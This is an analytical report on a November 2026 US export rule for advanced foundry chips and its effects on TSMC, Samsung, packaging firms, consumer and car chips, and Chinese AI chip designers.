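TSMC had stopped Chinese orders in a similar way two years earlier. In early November 2024 it told customers in mainland China that it would stop taking orders for chips at 7 nm or below from 11 November, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*. Executives at several Chinese AI chip designers confirmed to Caixin that they had received such a message without further details. Caixin Global's *TSMC Suspends Shipments of More Advanced Chips to Mainland Clients, Sources Say* (2024) described the stop as temporary.

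TSMC imposed the curbs because the US Commerce Department had sent it a letter restricting chips for AI accelerators and graphics processors, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). That report, too, relied on one unnamed person.

| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Letter to TSMC | Published rule for all foundries |
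| Nodes | 7 nm and below | 16 nm and below |
| Chips | AI accelerators and graphics processors | Nearly all logic chips |
| Designers | Chinese | Chinese, and others linked to the listed countries |

Washington wanted the 2024 halt to broadly limit Chinese use of TSMC's 7 nm and more advanced processes, while TSMC tried to confine it to AI chip customers, according to TechNode's *TSMC halts supply of 7nm and below AI chips to mainland China* (2024). If that account is right, TSMC largely got the narrower limits it wanted. The 2026 rule imposes the broader limits and extends them to 16 nm, so it also covers many customers whose chips have nothing to do with AI.

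About nine weeks after the 2024 halt began, BIS published the 2025 foundry rule. Its transistor checks gave Chinese designers a defined way to order advanced chips, and some AI designers had apparently resumed or continued using TSMC's 7 nm process in 2026. In November BIS removed those checks, so the suspended orders can resume only if BIS grants licences or changes the rule again.

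## What Samsung and the packaging companies stopped

Samsung has told Chinese customers that it will hold back certain processors while licence applications are pending in Washington. The Financial Times reported this on 19 November, citing several people, according to *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담* (이, 2026) in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo.

Much less has been reported about this halt than about TSMC's. The South Korean accounts do not say which process nodes Samsung has stopped, whether it is still processing unfinished wafers, or whether it offers customers older nodes instead. They include no statement from Samsung, and all of them rely on the Financial Times for news of the suspension, so they count as one source.

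The rule gives some idea of which chips Samsung had to stop. Samsung's 14 nm process was its first with non-planar transistors, so the presumption covers logic chips made on that process and newer ones, but not those made on its planar 28 nm process. Samsung's large chip factory in Xi'an, China, makes flash memory. Its foundry plants are in South Korea and the United States, so the chips they make have to cross a border to reach customers in China.

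### Baidu's Kunlun and ByteDance

박 reports that the Financial Times named two Chinese customers of Samsung, Kunlun, which is the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. 박 adds that Samsung has not stopped all chip supplies to them and that the volume on hold is unconfirmed. This wording suggests that Samsung may have stopped some of their chips, but it does not establish that either company has missed a delivery. Samsung could still supply them with ordinary memory, for example, because the presumption applies only to logic chips.

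Baidu has used Samsung for years. In December 2019 they announced that Samsung would mass-produce Baidu's first Kunlun processor at 14 nm and package it with HBM. They gave its speed as 260 trillion operations per second. If that figure is for 8-bit operations, the chip has a TPP of 2,080 and would fall outside 3A090.a if its die were larger than about 351 mm², though a neighbouring entry for weaker data-centre chips might still cover it.

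The chip would have passed the old transistor check, as would almost any single-die chip at that node. Samsung would now need a licence to deliver it.

Baidu moved to 7 nm with its second-generation Kunlun chip in 2021. It is unclear which Kunlun generations Samsung still makes, so the 14 nm chip is only an example of the kind of order the rule can affect.

Mo, Potkin and Pan (2026) reported for Reuters in February that ByteDance was developing a chip for AI inference (running models that are already trained) and was in talks with Samsung to manufacture it. ByteDance wanted samples by the end of March and at least 100,000 chips in 2026. One source said production could gradually rise to 350,000.

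ByteDance disputed the accuracy of reports about its chip project, according to OODA Loop's *ByteDance reportedly working with Samsung on AI chip amid US curbs*. Samsung declined to comment, according to Particle.news' *ByteDance in Samsung Talks for 'SeedChip' AI Processor as Company Disputes Report*. The Financial Times described ByteDance as a Samsung customer in November, which makes it more likely that the talks led to an order but doesn't show that Samsung was producing this particular chip.

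Other chips that ByteDance was developing might explain the relationship. Chen (2026) reports in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that ByteDance was working with the American company Qualcomm on a general-purpose processor for its data centres, partly to secure foundry capacity. The presumption would also cover this processor if a foundry made it at an advanced node, although Qualcomm is an approved designer. Samsung could then need to know whether BIS would treat Qualcomm or ByteDance as the designer.

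A halt at Samsung could also affect ByteDance indirectly. In June, ByteDance was in talks to buy AI chips from Baidu, according to Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026). If Samsung makes the chips that Baidu planned to sell, ByteDance could be short of both its own processors and Baidu's.

### Why Chinese designers went to Samsung

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had depended on TSMC to make their chips, and ByteDance had worked with it on AI processors, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. When TSMC stopped making AI chips at 7 nm and below for Chinese customers in November 2024, DIGITIMES reported that observers expected the four companies to turn to Samsung and to SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry.

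According to the same article, Samsung was unlikely to help much because it also uses American technology and was cautious about breaking US rules. Two months later, the 2025 foundry rule set out when any foundry could supply a Chinese designer without a licence. A designer whose chip was below the limits could then approach Samsung and reasonably expect to get it delivered.

ByteDance's negotiations with Samsung also included access to memory chips, which were in exceptionally short supply. One source told Mo and colleagues that this made the deal particularly attractive. Particle.news reports that the chips were high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC does not make HBM, so its customers have to buy it elsewhere, whereas Samsung can make both the processor and the memory and package them together.

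This combination also had a legal advantage. BIS presumes it will deny licences for HBM sold separately to China, but its entry for HBM excludes memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS classifies such a package by its processor, so a Chinese designer could obtain HBM inside a finished chip when it had little hope of a licence for the memory alone. The November rule blocks this route too if the processor comes from an advanced node.

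### How much the orders matter to Samsung

Samsung does not publish its foundry's revenue or the Chinese share of it. TrendForce, a market research firm, estimated the foundry's revenue at about $3.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 6.8 per cent of the world market, against 71 per cent for TSMC. If 10 per cent of that revenue came from affected customers, it would amount to about $320 million a quarter.

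The reported ByteDance order looks small beside that. The chip's size is unknown, but if the die measures 400 mm² and 70 per cent of the dies work, a wafer yields about 100 good chips.

| Chips | Wafers | Cost at $10,000 a wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 350,000 | 3,500 | $35 million |

Even the larger order would equal only about 1 per cent of one quarter's foundry revenue. ByteDance would not be a major customer even if a newer process or a bigger die raised the cost several times over. By comparison, Samsung's 2025 contract with Tesla is worth $16.5 billion and runs until 2033.

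The memory may be worth more than the wafers. On these assumptions, a good die costs about $100, while a single stack of HBM can sell for several hundred dollars. Samsung should be able to sell that memory easily to someone else during a shortage. The foundry work would be harder to replace, because a processor designed for ByteDance has no other buyer and fewer large customers are waiting for Samsung's advanced production lines than for TSMC's.

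Bitcoin-mining chips may be a larger part of the exposure. South Korean media reported in late 2025 that the mining-machine makers MicroBT and Canaan had ordered chips on Samsung's 2 nm process. MicroBT is Chinese and Canaan is headquartered in Singapore, so neither could now use a transistor check for such chips. It is unclear whether Samsung has suspended either order.

Samsung attributed its foundry's weak earnings in the second quarter of 2025 partly to inventory write-downs caused by US restrictions on advanced AI chips for China, and partly to low use of its older production lines. Chinese AI orders were therefore large enough to affect the foundry's earnings, but the write-downs came more than a year before the current suspensions and cannot be used to estimate their size.

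### What an approved packaging company did

Before November, a transistor count by a packaging company on BIS's list could replace a licence. Some Chinese companies received their chips this way, according to the Financial Times report that 박 summarises.

Suppose a designer ordered 7 nm dies of 150 mm² each from a foundry that rated its process at 90 million transistors per mm². By the quick estimate, two dies in one package would have 27 billion transistors, below the limit of 30 billion. Three would have 40.5 billion and fail. But if the dies had the A100's actual density, the three would contain about 29.7 billion, and the packaging company could clear them by examining the design files.

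이 calls this arrangement a "fast track" in the trade newspaper ETNews. The name fits because counting transistors takes far less time than a licence application, which normally takes roughly 39 days even when uncontested.

An approved company may still package chips for a Chinese designer, but its count no longer affects whether those chips need a licence.

The approved companies have also lost an advantage over packaging companies in China. A Chinese designer used to have a reason to pay an approved company even if a local one was cheaper. Now it needs a licence to receive the chips either way, so it might ask for permission to have the wafers packaged in China. US officials may prefer a packaging company they have vetted, but they would decide case by case.

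An approved company's count is as useful as before to a small designer in South Korea or Japan with no links to the listed countries. It may become more useful in January, when designers that have not applied for approved status can no longer rely on their own data sheets. The packaging companies could then gain some business from allied countries while losing Chinese work.

### Which packaging companies are exposed

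Six of the 24 companies on BIS's list are South Korean, according to 이. Their usual work varies widely, and much of it falls outside the presumption.

| Company | Main work relevant here | Does the presumption cover such chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Makes and packages processors and memory | Advanced processors, yes |
| Doosan Tesna | Tests phone processors and camera sensors | Phone processors, yes |
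| LB Semicon | Prepares and tests display driver chips | Mostly no |
| Nepes | Packages power-management and other small chips | Mostly no |
| SFA Semicon | Packages memory | No |
| Steco | Packages display driver chips | Mostly no |

Makers of display drivers and power-management chips mostly use older planar processes, so Samsung and Doosan Tesna appear more exposed than the other four. The effect on those two depends on how many of the advanced chips they handle come from designers in the listed countries. Doosan Tesna works largely for Samsung, so it could lose testing work if Samsung's Chinese orders stay on hold, even without Chinese customers.

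Amkor and ASE Technology, the largest independent packaging companies on the list, both have plants in Malaysia, one of the five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement. Washington sees a higher than normal risk of diversion to China in these countries, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). If a South Korean designer without trusted status has a chip that fails the transistor check, it might therefore have the chip packaged in South Korea rather than Malaysia to avoid needing a licence for the wafers.

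### The South Korean industry's concerns

이's article in ETNews describes fears that the rule will harm South Korea's foundry and packaging businesses. A company that handled many orders from small designers, the main users of the fast track, has reason to worry. But the article appeared on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, so the damage it describes is a prediction, and it mentions no cancelled contracts.

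A South Korean start-up that is neither approved nor authorized can still use a transistor check if it has no links to the listed countries. 이's description in Segye Ilbo could make the rule seem broader than it is. It says BIS now requires foundries and packaging companies to obtain a licence for exports to any country if the designer of certain advanced chips is neither approved nor authorized, which would mean a licence for every advanced chip the start-up designs.

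The strongest evidence of lost business so far is the Financial Times report that Samsung suspended deliveries. The suspended orders will be lost only if BIS refuses the licence or the customer gives up waiting, and neither Samsung nor the other five South Korean companies have reported losing an order this way.

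## Effects on phone, television and car chips

The presumption depends on the manufacturing process, and a foundry can use the same process for a phone processor and a data-centre AI chip. Both kinds of chip have needed a licence since 19 November, when Chinese designers could no longer use the transistor checks.

The 2025 foundry rule had no exemption for chips with non-AI uses, only the transistor checks. Most chips that passed those checks were probably not for AI, but a small AI chip could pass too. Press accounts describe the change a little differently. 박, summarising the Financial Times, writes that companies could previously avoid the licence requirement by proving that a chip was not for AI. Faisal also refers to an exemption for chips with other uses, such as phones.

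The brand on the finished product doesn't show whether its chips need a licence. That depends mainly on who designed them.

### Phones

Sputnik's *英媒：台积电与三星公司因美国限制暂停部分对华供货* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that TSMC makes processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones. This is true, but most of these phones use chips designed by Qualcomm or MediaTek, which are both approved designers. TSMC can rely on their data sheets, and the presumption doesn't apply when they sell the chips to a Chinese phone maker, so these deliveries should continue.

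Xiaomi also designs its own processors. The Xring O1, which it launched in May 2025 in a phone and a tablet, has 19 billion transistors on a 109 mm² die, and TSMC makes it at 3 nm. Even if TSMC rated that process at 250 million transistors per mm², the quick estimate would come to about 27 billion, so the chip would have passed the old check, but it now needs a licence.

Faisal names Xiaomi among the customers affected by TSMC's halt but doesn't say which chip is on hold. すまほん!!'s *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026) suggests that the newer Xring O3 may be in danger, but only as a question in its headline. Xiaomi can keep selling its many phones with Qualcomm and MediaTek processors, but it can't easily put one of those processors into a phone built around an Xring chip, because the circuit board and much of the software would have to change.

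Oppo closed its chip design unit in 2023, so reports that TSMC makes processors for its phones probably refer to chips designed by Qualcomm and MediaTek. Vivo also buys its main processors, but it has designed imaging chips, including the 6 nm V3 from 2023. If a foreign foundry makes the current version, that chip could need a licence even though the phone's main processor does not. Huawei's phone processors are a separate case because the Chinese foundry SMIC makes them.

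Cheap phones may contain the largest number of affected phone chips. Unisoc, a Shanghai designer, supplied about 10 per cent of the world's smartphone processors in early 2025, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. In a market of roughly 1.2 billion phones a year, that would be about 120 million chips. Some use 28 nm and are outside the presumption, but Unisoc has also used TSMC's 12 nm and 6 nm processes. Its customers include non-Chinese brands such as Finland's HMD, which used a 12 nm Unisoc processor in its Nokia G22. A European company's phone can therefore depend on a US licence that a Xiaomi phone with a MediaTek chip doesn't need.

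Officials may well license phone chips, but it is unclear how many phones the wait for licenses could delay. Sputnik reports that Chinese phone makers were already struggling with component shortages and sharply rising memory prices.

### Televisions

Morales mentions television chips among the products under threat but names no designer, and it is unclear whether any television chip has been held up.

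MediaTek is a leading supplier of television processors, and Realtek, another approved designer, makes them too. A Hisense or TCL television with a MediaTek chip is in the same position as a Xiaomi phone with one.

Chinese designers are more exposed. Amlogic, a Shanghai company that relies on TSMC, has sold 12 nm and 6 nm processors for televisions and set-top boxes. TSMC would now need a licence to deliver these, but the presumption does not cover Amlogic's planar 28 nm chips.

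TSMC's offer of older processes is more useful to television designers than to phone designers. At the density of Nvidia's 28 nm GM200, a television chip with 2.5 billion transistors would measure about 190 mm², nearly twice its size at 16 nm. It would cost more and use more electricity, but a television has room for it and runs on mains power. Xiaomi's Xring O1 phone chip would measure more than 1,400 mm² at 28 nm, well above the largest die a standard lithography machine can print, so Xiaomi would have to design a much weaker chip.

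### Cars

InternetUA reports that cars contain many 14 and 16 nm chips. Their most powerful processors use newer nodes. A driver-assistance chip runs neural networks that interpret camera and radar data. A cockpit chip runs the screens and entertainment, and is closer to a phone processor. The Longying One, a 7 nm cockpit chip from the Chinese designer SiEngine, has 8.8 billion transistors, less than a third of the old limit.

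A carmaker's nationality also isn't always a reliable guide to whether the rule restricts its chips. Tesla is an approved designer, so a foundry doesn't need a licence to deliver Tesla's own chips for cars built in Shanghai if the chips are below the performance thresholds. Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, said in November 2025 that Volkswagen had chosen its Turing driving chip. Volkswagen therefore depends on a chip whose designer can't use any of the exemptions.

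#### The reported stoppages

TSMC and Samsung have paused some advanced car-chip projects for Chinese customers, according to Sina Auto's *台积电三星暂停部分中国车规芯片项目* (2026), a second-hand report from 8 December. It says the pauses cover chips in development and others in trial production, packaging or testing, but doesn't link any customer to a specific paused project. Pausing development doesn't immediately disrupt car production, but it could delay later models.

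According to the report, the driving chips that NIO, Xpeng and Li Auto designed for their own cars are made at 5 nm, and some of the main products of Horizon Robotics and Black Sesame are made at 7 nm. Horizon Robotics and Black Sesame are Chinese suppliers that sell driving chips to many carmakers.

#### Horizon Robotics

Horizon's founder, Yu Kai, gave the most detailed company statement in a post on the social network Weibo on 1 December, reproduced in *地平线创始人余凯回应 BIS 新规影响* (杨, 2026). Yu says Horizon has four months' stock of some chips and six months' stock of others, while some are still shipping. He doesn't mention a halt at TSMC, but his distinction between chips in stock and chips still shipping suggests that new deliveries of some products have stopped.

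Yu calls licensing a formality and expects approvals within one to three months. He says some applications have already reached the last step. That is surprisingly quick, because the rule had been in force for 12 days and an uncontested application normally takes about 39 days. Horizon may have applied for those licenses before November.

His timetable leaves little room for a delay in manufacturing. Counting from 1 December, the four-month stock runs out at the start of April 2027 and the six-month stock at the start of June. If the foundry starts new wafers only after the licence arrives, and production and packaging take three and a half months, chips licensed on 1 January would arrive in mid-April. Chips licensed on 1 March would arrive in mid-June, after both stocks have run out. Horizon would avoid a gap in supply only if finished or half-finished chips are waiting at the foundry, or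 if carmakers use fewer chips than planned.

Yu has an interest in reassuring customers and shareholders, but he acknowledged a problem. Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics' Yu Kai Responds to BIS New Rules* (2026) reports that his immediate priority is smooth production.

Horizon announced in September that it had produced more than 15 million Journey driving chips, according to DIGITIMES's *Black Sesame, Horizon Robotics unveil China's smart driving chip race* (2026). That total is a poor guide to how many chips are affected, because it covers several generations. TSMC made the Journey 2 at 28 nm, which is outside the presumption. It made the Journey 3 and 5 at 16 nm and the Journey 6 family at 7 nm.

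Horizon's long-term answer is to license its technology to customers, who then design their own chips and choose a foundry. Yu says this is why some chips based on Horizon's technology are still shipping. This arrangement doesn't by itself remove the export licence requirement. If a Chinese carmaker designs the chip and TSMC makes it at 7 nm, the presumption still applies. The arrangement helps if, for instance, the customer uses a foundry in China or is a trusted designer from an allied country, though in the second case BIS might still ask whether Horizon was the real designer.

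#### Black Sesame

Black Sesame says BIS has ruled on its A2000 driving chip and that the company can sell the chip worldwide without a licence, according to ITBear's *黑芝麻智能称华山A2000获BIS裁定 全球销售无需申请许可* (2026). If so, BIS has been willing to judge at least one Chinese driving chip on its merits.

It is unclear whether BIS made the ruling before or after 19 November, and whether it covers delivery by the foundry as well as later sales. The second question matters because the presumption binds the foundry but not later sellers. A ruling that expressly covered the foundry's delivery would settle whether the foundry may deliver this chip, and would give other Chinese designers a good reason to request similar rulings.

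#### Some driving chips are as fast as AI processors

Yu argues that Horizon's chips fall far short of the data-centre processors BIS wants to restrict. The companies' advertised speeds allow a rough check. The table treats them as speeds for ordinary 8-bit calculations, which overstates the performance of any chip whose advertised speed is a "sparse" one.

| Chip | Node | Advertised speed, trillion operations per second | TPP at 8 bits |
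|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Journey 6M | 7 nm | 128 | 1,024 |
| Horizon Journey 6P | 7 nm | 560 | 4,480 |
| Xpeng Turing | 5 nm | about 750 | about 6,000 |
| NIO NX9031 | 5 nm | about 1,000 | about 8,000 |

Yu's claim holds for the Journey 6M. The 6P's TPP is close to the 4,800 threshold and to the A100's 4,992, although the 6P uses ordinary memory instead of HBM. On these figures, the Xpeng and NIO chips would fall under 3A090.a even without the presumption.

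NIO says the NX9031 has more than 50 billion transistors. The chip would therefore also have failed the old transistor check, so its formal status barely changed in November. NIO began delivering cars with the chip in March 2025, after the 2025 foundry rule took effect. The company may have had stock, a licence or an individual release from BIS. Sina Auto's statement that foundries could previously clear advanced car chips under certain conditions may be right for many such chips, but it doesn't explain the NX9031.

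#### How long carmakers can wait

Supply-chain sources told Sina Auto that the car industry usually keeps four to six months of chips in stock, and that switching a car model to a different chip takes seven to eight months on average. A carmaker that starts switching at once and receives no more of its old chips would therefore go one to four months without chips. If it first waits three months for a licence that BIS then refuses, the gap grows to between four and seven months.

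Several carmakers have already asked suppliers about alternatives, according to the same report. An inquiry is an easy precaution and doesn't mean a carmaker has decided to switch. Nvidia's Orin processor is an obvious candidate, since many Chinese cars already use it and Nvidia is an approved designer. If carmakers did switch, American chip companies would win orders that would otherwise go to the Chinese designers Beijing wants to support.

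### Was the breadth intended?

The effect on consumer chips is probably a side effect. BIS's press release doesn't mention phones, televisions or cars, and the summary of the rule includes no softer licensing policy for them. Morrison Foerster writes that some of the revisions were not generally anticipated and will have "major implications for a broad set of industries".

BIS is very unlikely to have overlooked these chips, though. It created the transistor checks in 2025 because a package under the limit was unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, so it knew that withdrawing them would mostly affect other products. According to the summary, BIS also gets oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced production abroad, whatever they make there. BIS probably meant to cover consumer chips, at least formally, and may have underestimated how abruptly foundries would stop deliveries.

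A foundry can count transistors without trusting the customer, which weakens the argument that the test has to be this broad to prevent cheating. The old checks were weak because a small AI chip could pass them and a designer could split a large processor across several packages.

For television chips, a limit of 5 billion transistors would largely fix both weaknesses. A package of that size with the A100's proportions would have a TPP of about 460, so a designer would need 11 of them to match one A100. The limit would exempt most television chips but very little useful AI hardware.

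It would not exempt the best phone chips. A limit high enough for the Xring O1, say 20 billion transistors, would also allow an AI chip with a TPP of about 1,840, which the density criterion places in 3A090.a if the chip is for data centres. The two chips could have the same number of transistors and come from the same factory, so officials would have to tell them apart by checking how much of the die does AI arithmetic, how the chip connects to memory and whether it can work closely with many others.

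Some driving chips are powerful AI processors. A company could in principle install them in servers to run models, though they would be slower and less convenient than chips built for the purpose. Exempting everything labelled as a car chip would encourage the false descriptions that BIS wants to stop. Some form of individual review is easier to justify for an NX9031 than for a television chip, even if nearly all driving chips end up in cars.

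## What Chinese AI chip designers can still do

TSMC's halt could close "one of the last remaining routes" to powerful AI processors for Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. How much they have lost depends on which designers still used that route in 2026 and how good a chip they could get from it.

### What TSMC and Samsung still made

Most of the large Chinese AI chip designers had already moved production of their main products to Chinese foundries. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) names seven that relied on N+2, SMIC's 7 nm-class process, for their high-end chips.

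The investor Miao Tianyi explains in 财经杂志's *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026) that Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads are on the Entity List, which had long restricted their access to advanced foreign nodes. Miao considers Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, two Shanghai designers not on the list, the most exposed to the November rule. Both had kept TSMC and other foreign foundries as an option for their next high-end chips.

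Chinese designers shipped roughly 1.6 million AI chips in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. The total is an estimate based on Huawei's share and Tom's Hardware's shipment figures for the four largest suppliers.

| Designer | Reported foundries | Chips shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | SMIC, plus a stock of TSMC dies | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | SMIC | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | SMIC and Samsung | about 116,000 |
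| Cambricon | SMIC | about 116,000 |
| Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX | Chinese foundries | part of the remaining 300,000 or so |
| Iluvatar, Enflame | Some access to foreign foundries | part of the remaining 300,000 or so |
| ByteDance | Samsung, according to press reports | none known |

The sources disagree about some companies. TrendForce says MetaX uses SMIC's 7 nm-class process, while Miao says it settled early on a Chinese 12 nm line. Kunlunxin may use SMIC for one generation of chips and Samsung for another. A person told Reuters that some Chinese AI designers still had 7 nm production at TSMC, but the published report doesn't name them.

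A designer that followed the rules could not get a very powerful chip from these foundries. At the A100's density, 30 billion transistors fill about 457 mm². A data-centre chip of that size avoids 3A090.a only if its TPP is below about 2,700 (5.92 × 457), or 54 per cent of the A100's. Even then, it would fall under the neighbouring entry for weaker data-centre chips, so the foundry would have to get a licence or notify BIS before sending it to China.

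Designers could legally get nearly as much performance from an older node, with less paperwork. Nvidia's V100 from 2017, which TSMC made at 12 nm, has 21.1 billion transistors on 815 mm² and a TPP of 2,000, so neither entry covers it. Nodes more advanced than 7 nm saved energy but did not raise the legal performance limit, because they fit 30 billion transistors on a smaller die, which reaches the density criterion at a lower TPP.

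The H100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. A Chinese designer would have needed six to eight of the best chips it could legally order to match one H100.

Iluvatar's first training chip, from 2021, was close to the control thresholds. TSMC made it at 7 nm with 24 billion transistors, and its advertised 147 trillion 16-bit operations per second give a TPP of 2,352. It would have passed the transistor check, but if its transistor density matched the A100's, its die would measure about 366 mm² and its performance density would be 6.4. An accurate data sheet would therefore have placed it in 3A090.a.

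A designer willing to misstate its chip's performance could get a more powerful chip made. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and twice the A100's TPP per transistor. A chip with just under 30 billion transistors and the same TPP per transistor as the H100 would have a TPP of about 5,900.

These figures leave out memory, which may have been the more valuable part. The limits did not cover memory bandwidth, and a foreign foundry could deliver the processor with HBM already in the package. For running trained models, a modest processor with fast memory can be more useful than a faster one held back by slow memory.

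### Redesigning for 28 nm

A designer that takes up TSMC's offer of 28 nm loses four-fifths of the transistors that a full-size die could hold at 7 nm.

A 28 nm chip also runs slower. Nvidia's M40, a data-centre card built on the 28 nm GM200 chip, runs at about 1.1 GHz, while the 7 nm A100 runs at 1.4 GHz. If a full-size 28 nm die did as much work per transistor per cycle as the A100, its TPP would be about 1,050 at the A100's clock speed and about 830 at the M40's. Both are less than a third of what the old rule allowed at 7 nm.

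Energy use is harder to estimate. The 28 nm M40 card performs 7 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second on 250 watts, and the 250-watt version of the 7 nm A100 performs 19.5 trillion, so each operation takes about 2.8 times as much energy on the M40. Part of that difference comes from better design rather than the node. TSMC's own claims point to a larger gap. It advertised power savings at equal speed of about 70 per cent from 28 nm to 16 nm, 35 per cent from 16 nm to 10 nm and 40 per cent from 10 nm to 7 nm. Together, these would cut power by a factor of about 8.5.

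| | Full-size 28 nm die | 7 nm die within the old limits | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 11 billion | just under 30 billion | 80 billion |
| TPP | about 830 | up to about 2,700 | about 15,800 |
| Chips needed to match one H100 | 19 | 6 | 1 |

Nineteen 28 nm chips would use between 2.2 and 6.7 kilowatts to do the arithmetic of one H100, which uses 0.7.

A chip that handles only 8-bit whole numbers can reach a higher TPP. Google's first AI processor reached 736 at 28 nm on no more than 331 mm². Scaled up to a full-size die, it would reach about 1,900, and eight such chips would match an H100's TPP. But Google built it to run trained models, and training generally needs floating-point arithmetic. Its memory also supplied only 34 gigabytes per second, about a hundredth of the H100's rate.

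Designers can make up the lost computing power by using more chips, but each calculation then requires moving more data between them. If a designer splits a large matrix multiplication across a square grid of 16 chips, each chip does one-sixteenth of the arithmetic but exchanges about a quarter as much data with its neighbours as a single chip would have to read in. Each calculation therefore needs about four times as much traffic. Because TSMC won't provide advanced packaging, all of that traffic has to cross circuit boards and cables.

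Huawei does connect many weaker chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend processors, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. But each of those processors contains two large 7 nm-class dies and HBM, and is roughly 15 times as powerful as the 28 nm chip in the table.

TSMC's offer is also of little use to AI chip designers because they can get 28 nm chips in China. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) judges that Chinese foundries have shown they can fill their factories and make money at older nodes. A Chinese foundry has no reason to impose TSMC's conditions on HBM and packaging. If MetaX has its chips made on a Chinese 12 nm line, other designers could do the same and get about twice as many transistors per square millimetre as at 28 nm.

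### Manufacturing at SMIC

A Chinese company with a new design that BIS hasn't classified must now wait for individual approval or find a production line in mainland China, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (Economic Observer, 2026). For a 7 nm AI chip, the mainland option is SMIC. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls it China's only 7 nm-class foundry and reports that it ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026.

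#### Is there enough capacity?

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has room for more customers. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected Huawei's Ascend processors to need at most 20,000 a month and concluded that SMIC would no longer limit their production. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider that capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill.

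SMIC's accounts suggest that the higher figure is too high or that much of the capacity was not yet in use. At $10,000 a wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter. SMIC's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. More than half of that is unlikely to have come from 7 nm chips, because SMIC mainly makes older ones. Some of the capacity may also belong to factories that Huawei is building itself.

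The number of wafers Huawei needs depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a 137 mm² phone processor. At the same rate of defects, the yield is about 35 per cent for a 400 mm² die and 18 per cent for a 665 mm² die. A wafer would give about 50 working dies at 400 mm² but only 14 at 665 mm².

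This probably explains why Huawei switched to smaller dies. The 2026 Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, which SMIC makes on its newer N+3 process, compared with about 665 mm² per die in the 910C.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer. TrendForce estimated in December 2025 that N+3 yields were only around 20 per cent, and at that yield Huawei would need about 6,200 wafers a month. Either figure is small if SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month. But Huawei also needs phone processors, and 50 million of those at 137 mm² would take another 13,000 wafers a month. If SMIC's usable capacity is nearer 20,000, Huawei alone could fill most of it.

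A smaller designer would probably have to wait behind Huawei for advanced capacity at Chinese foundries. A private equity manager told 财经杂志 that some second-tier designers had originally gone abroad because those foundries gave their scarce advanced capacity to the leading companies.

#### How long a move takes

To move a design from TSMC to SMIC, engineers have to lay out the circuit again for SMIC's process, test it and order new masks, which could easily take nine months. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate of about eight months from a bare wafer to a packaged Ascend processor made at SMIC, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar nodes. On these estimates, a designer that started on 19 November 2026 would receive its first chips around April 2028.

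#### Denser chips without EUV

The most advanced foundries print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns. Every extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors.

Epoch AI reports that SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. It expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to fit 20 per cent more, and does not expect SMIC to get beyond a 5 nm-class process before the end of the decade. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a phone processor made on N+3 found that density had improved but a significant gap in energy efficiency remained.

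Chinese researchers have outlined a way to reach nodes below 3 nm with deep ultraviolet machines, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). This is a research plan, so it does not help a designer who needs wafers in 2027. Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic. The company reports that its first phone processor built this way has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint and uses 41 per cent less power. But stacking two large AI dies is much harder than stacking two small phone dies, and Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip with stacked logic until 2030.

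### Memory and packaging

A designer that gets wafers from SMIC still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production in 2026, ahead of wafers. Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated computing power. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about four-fifths.

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
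|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
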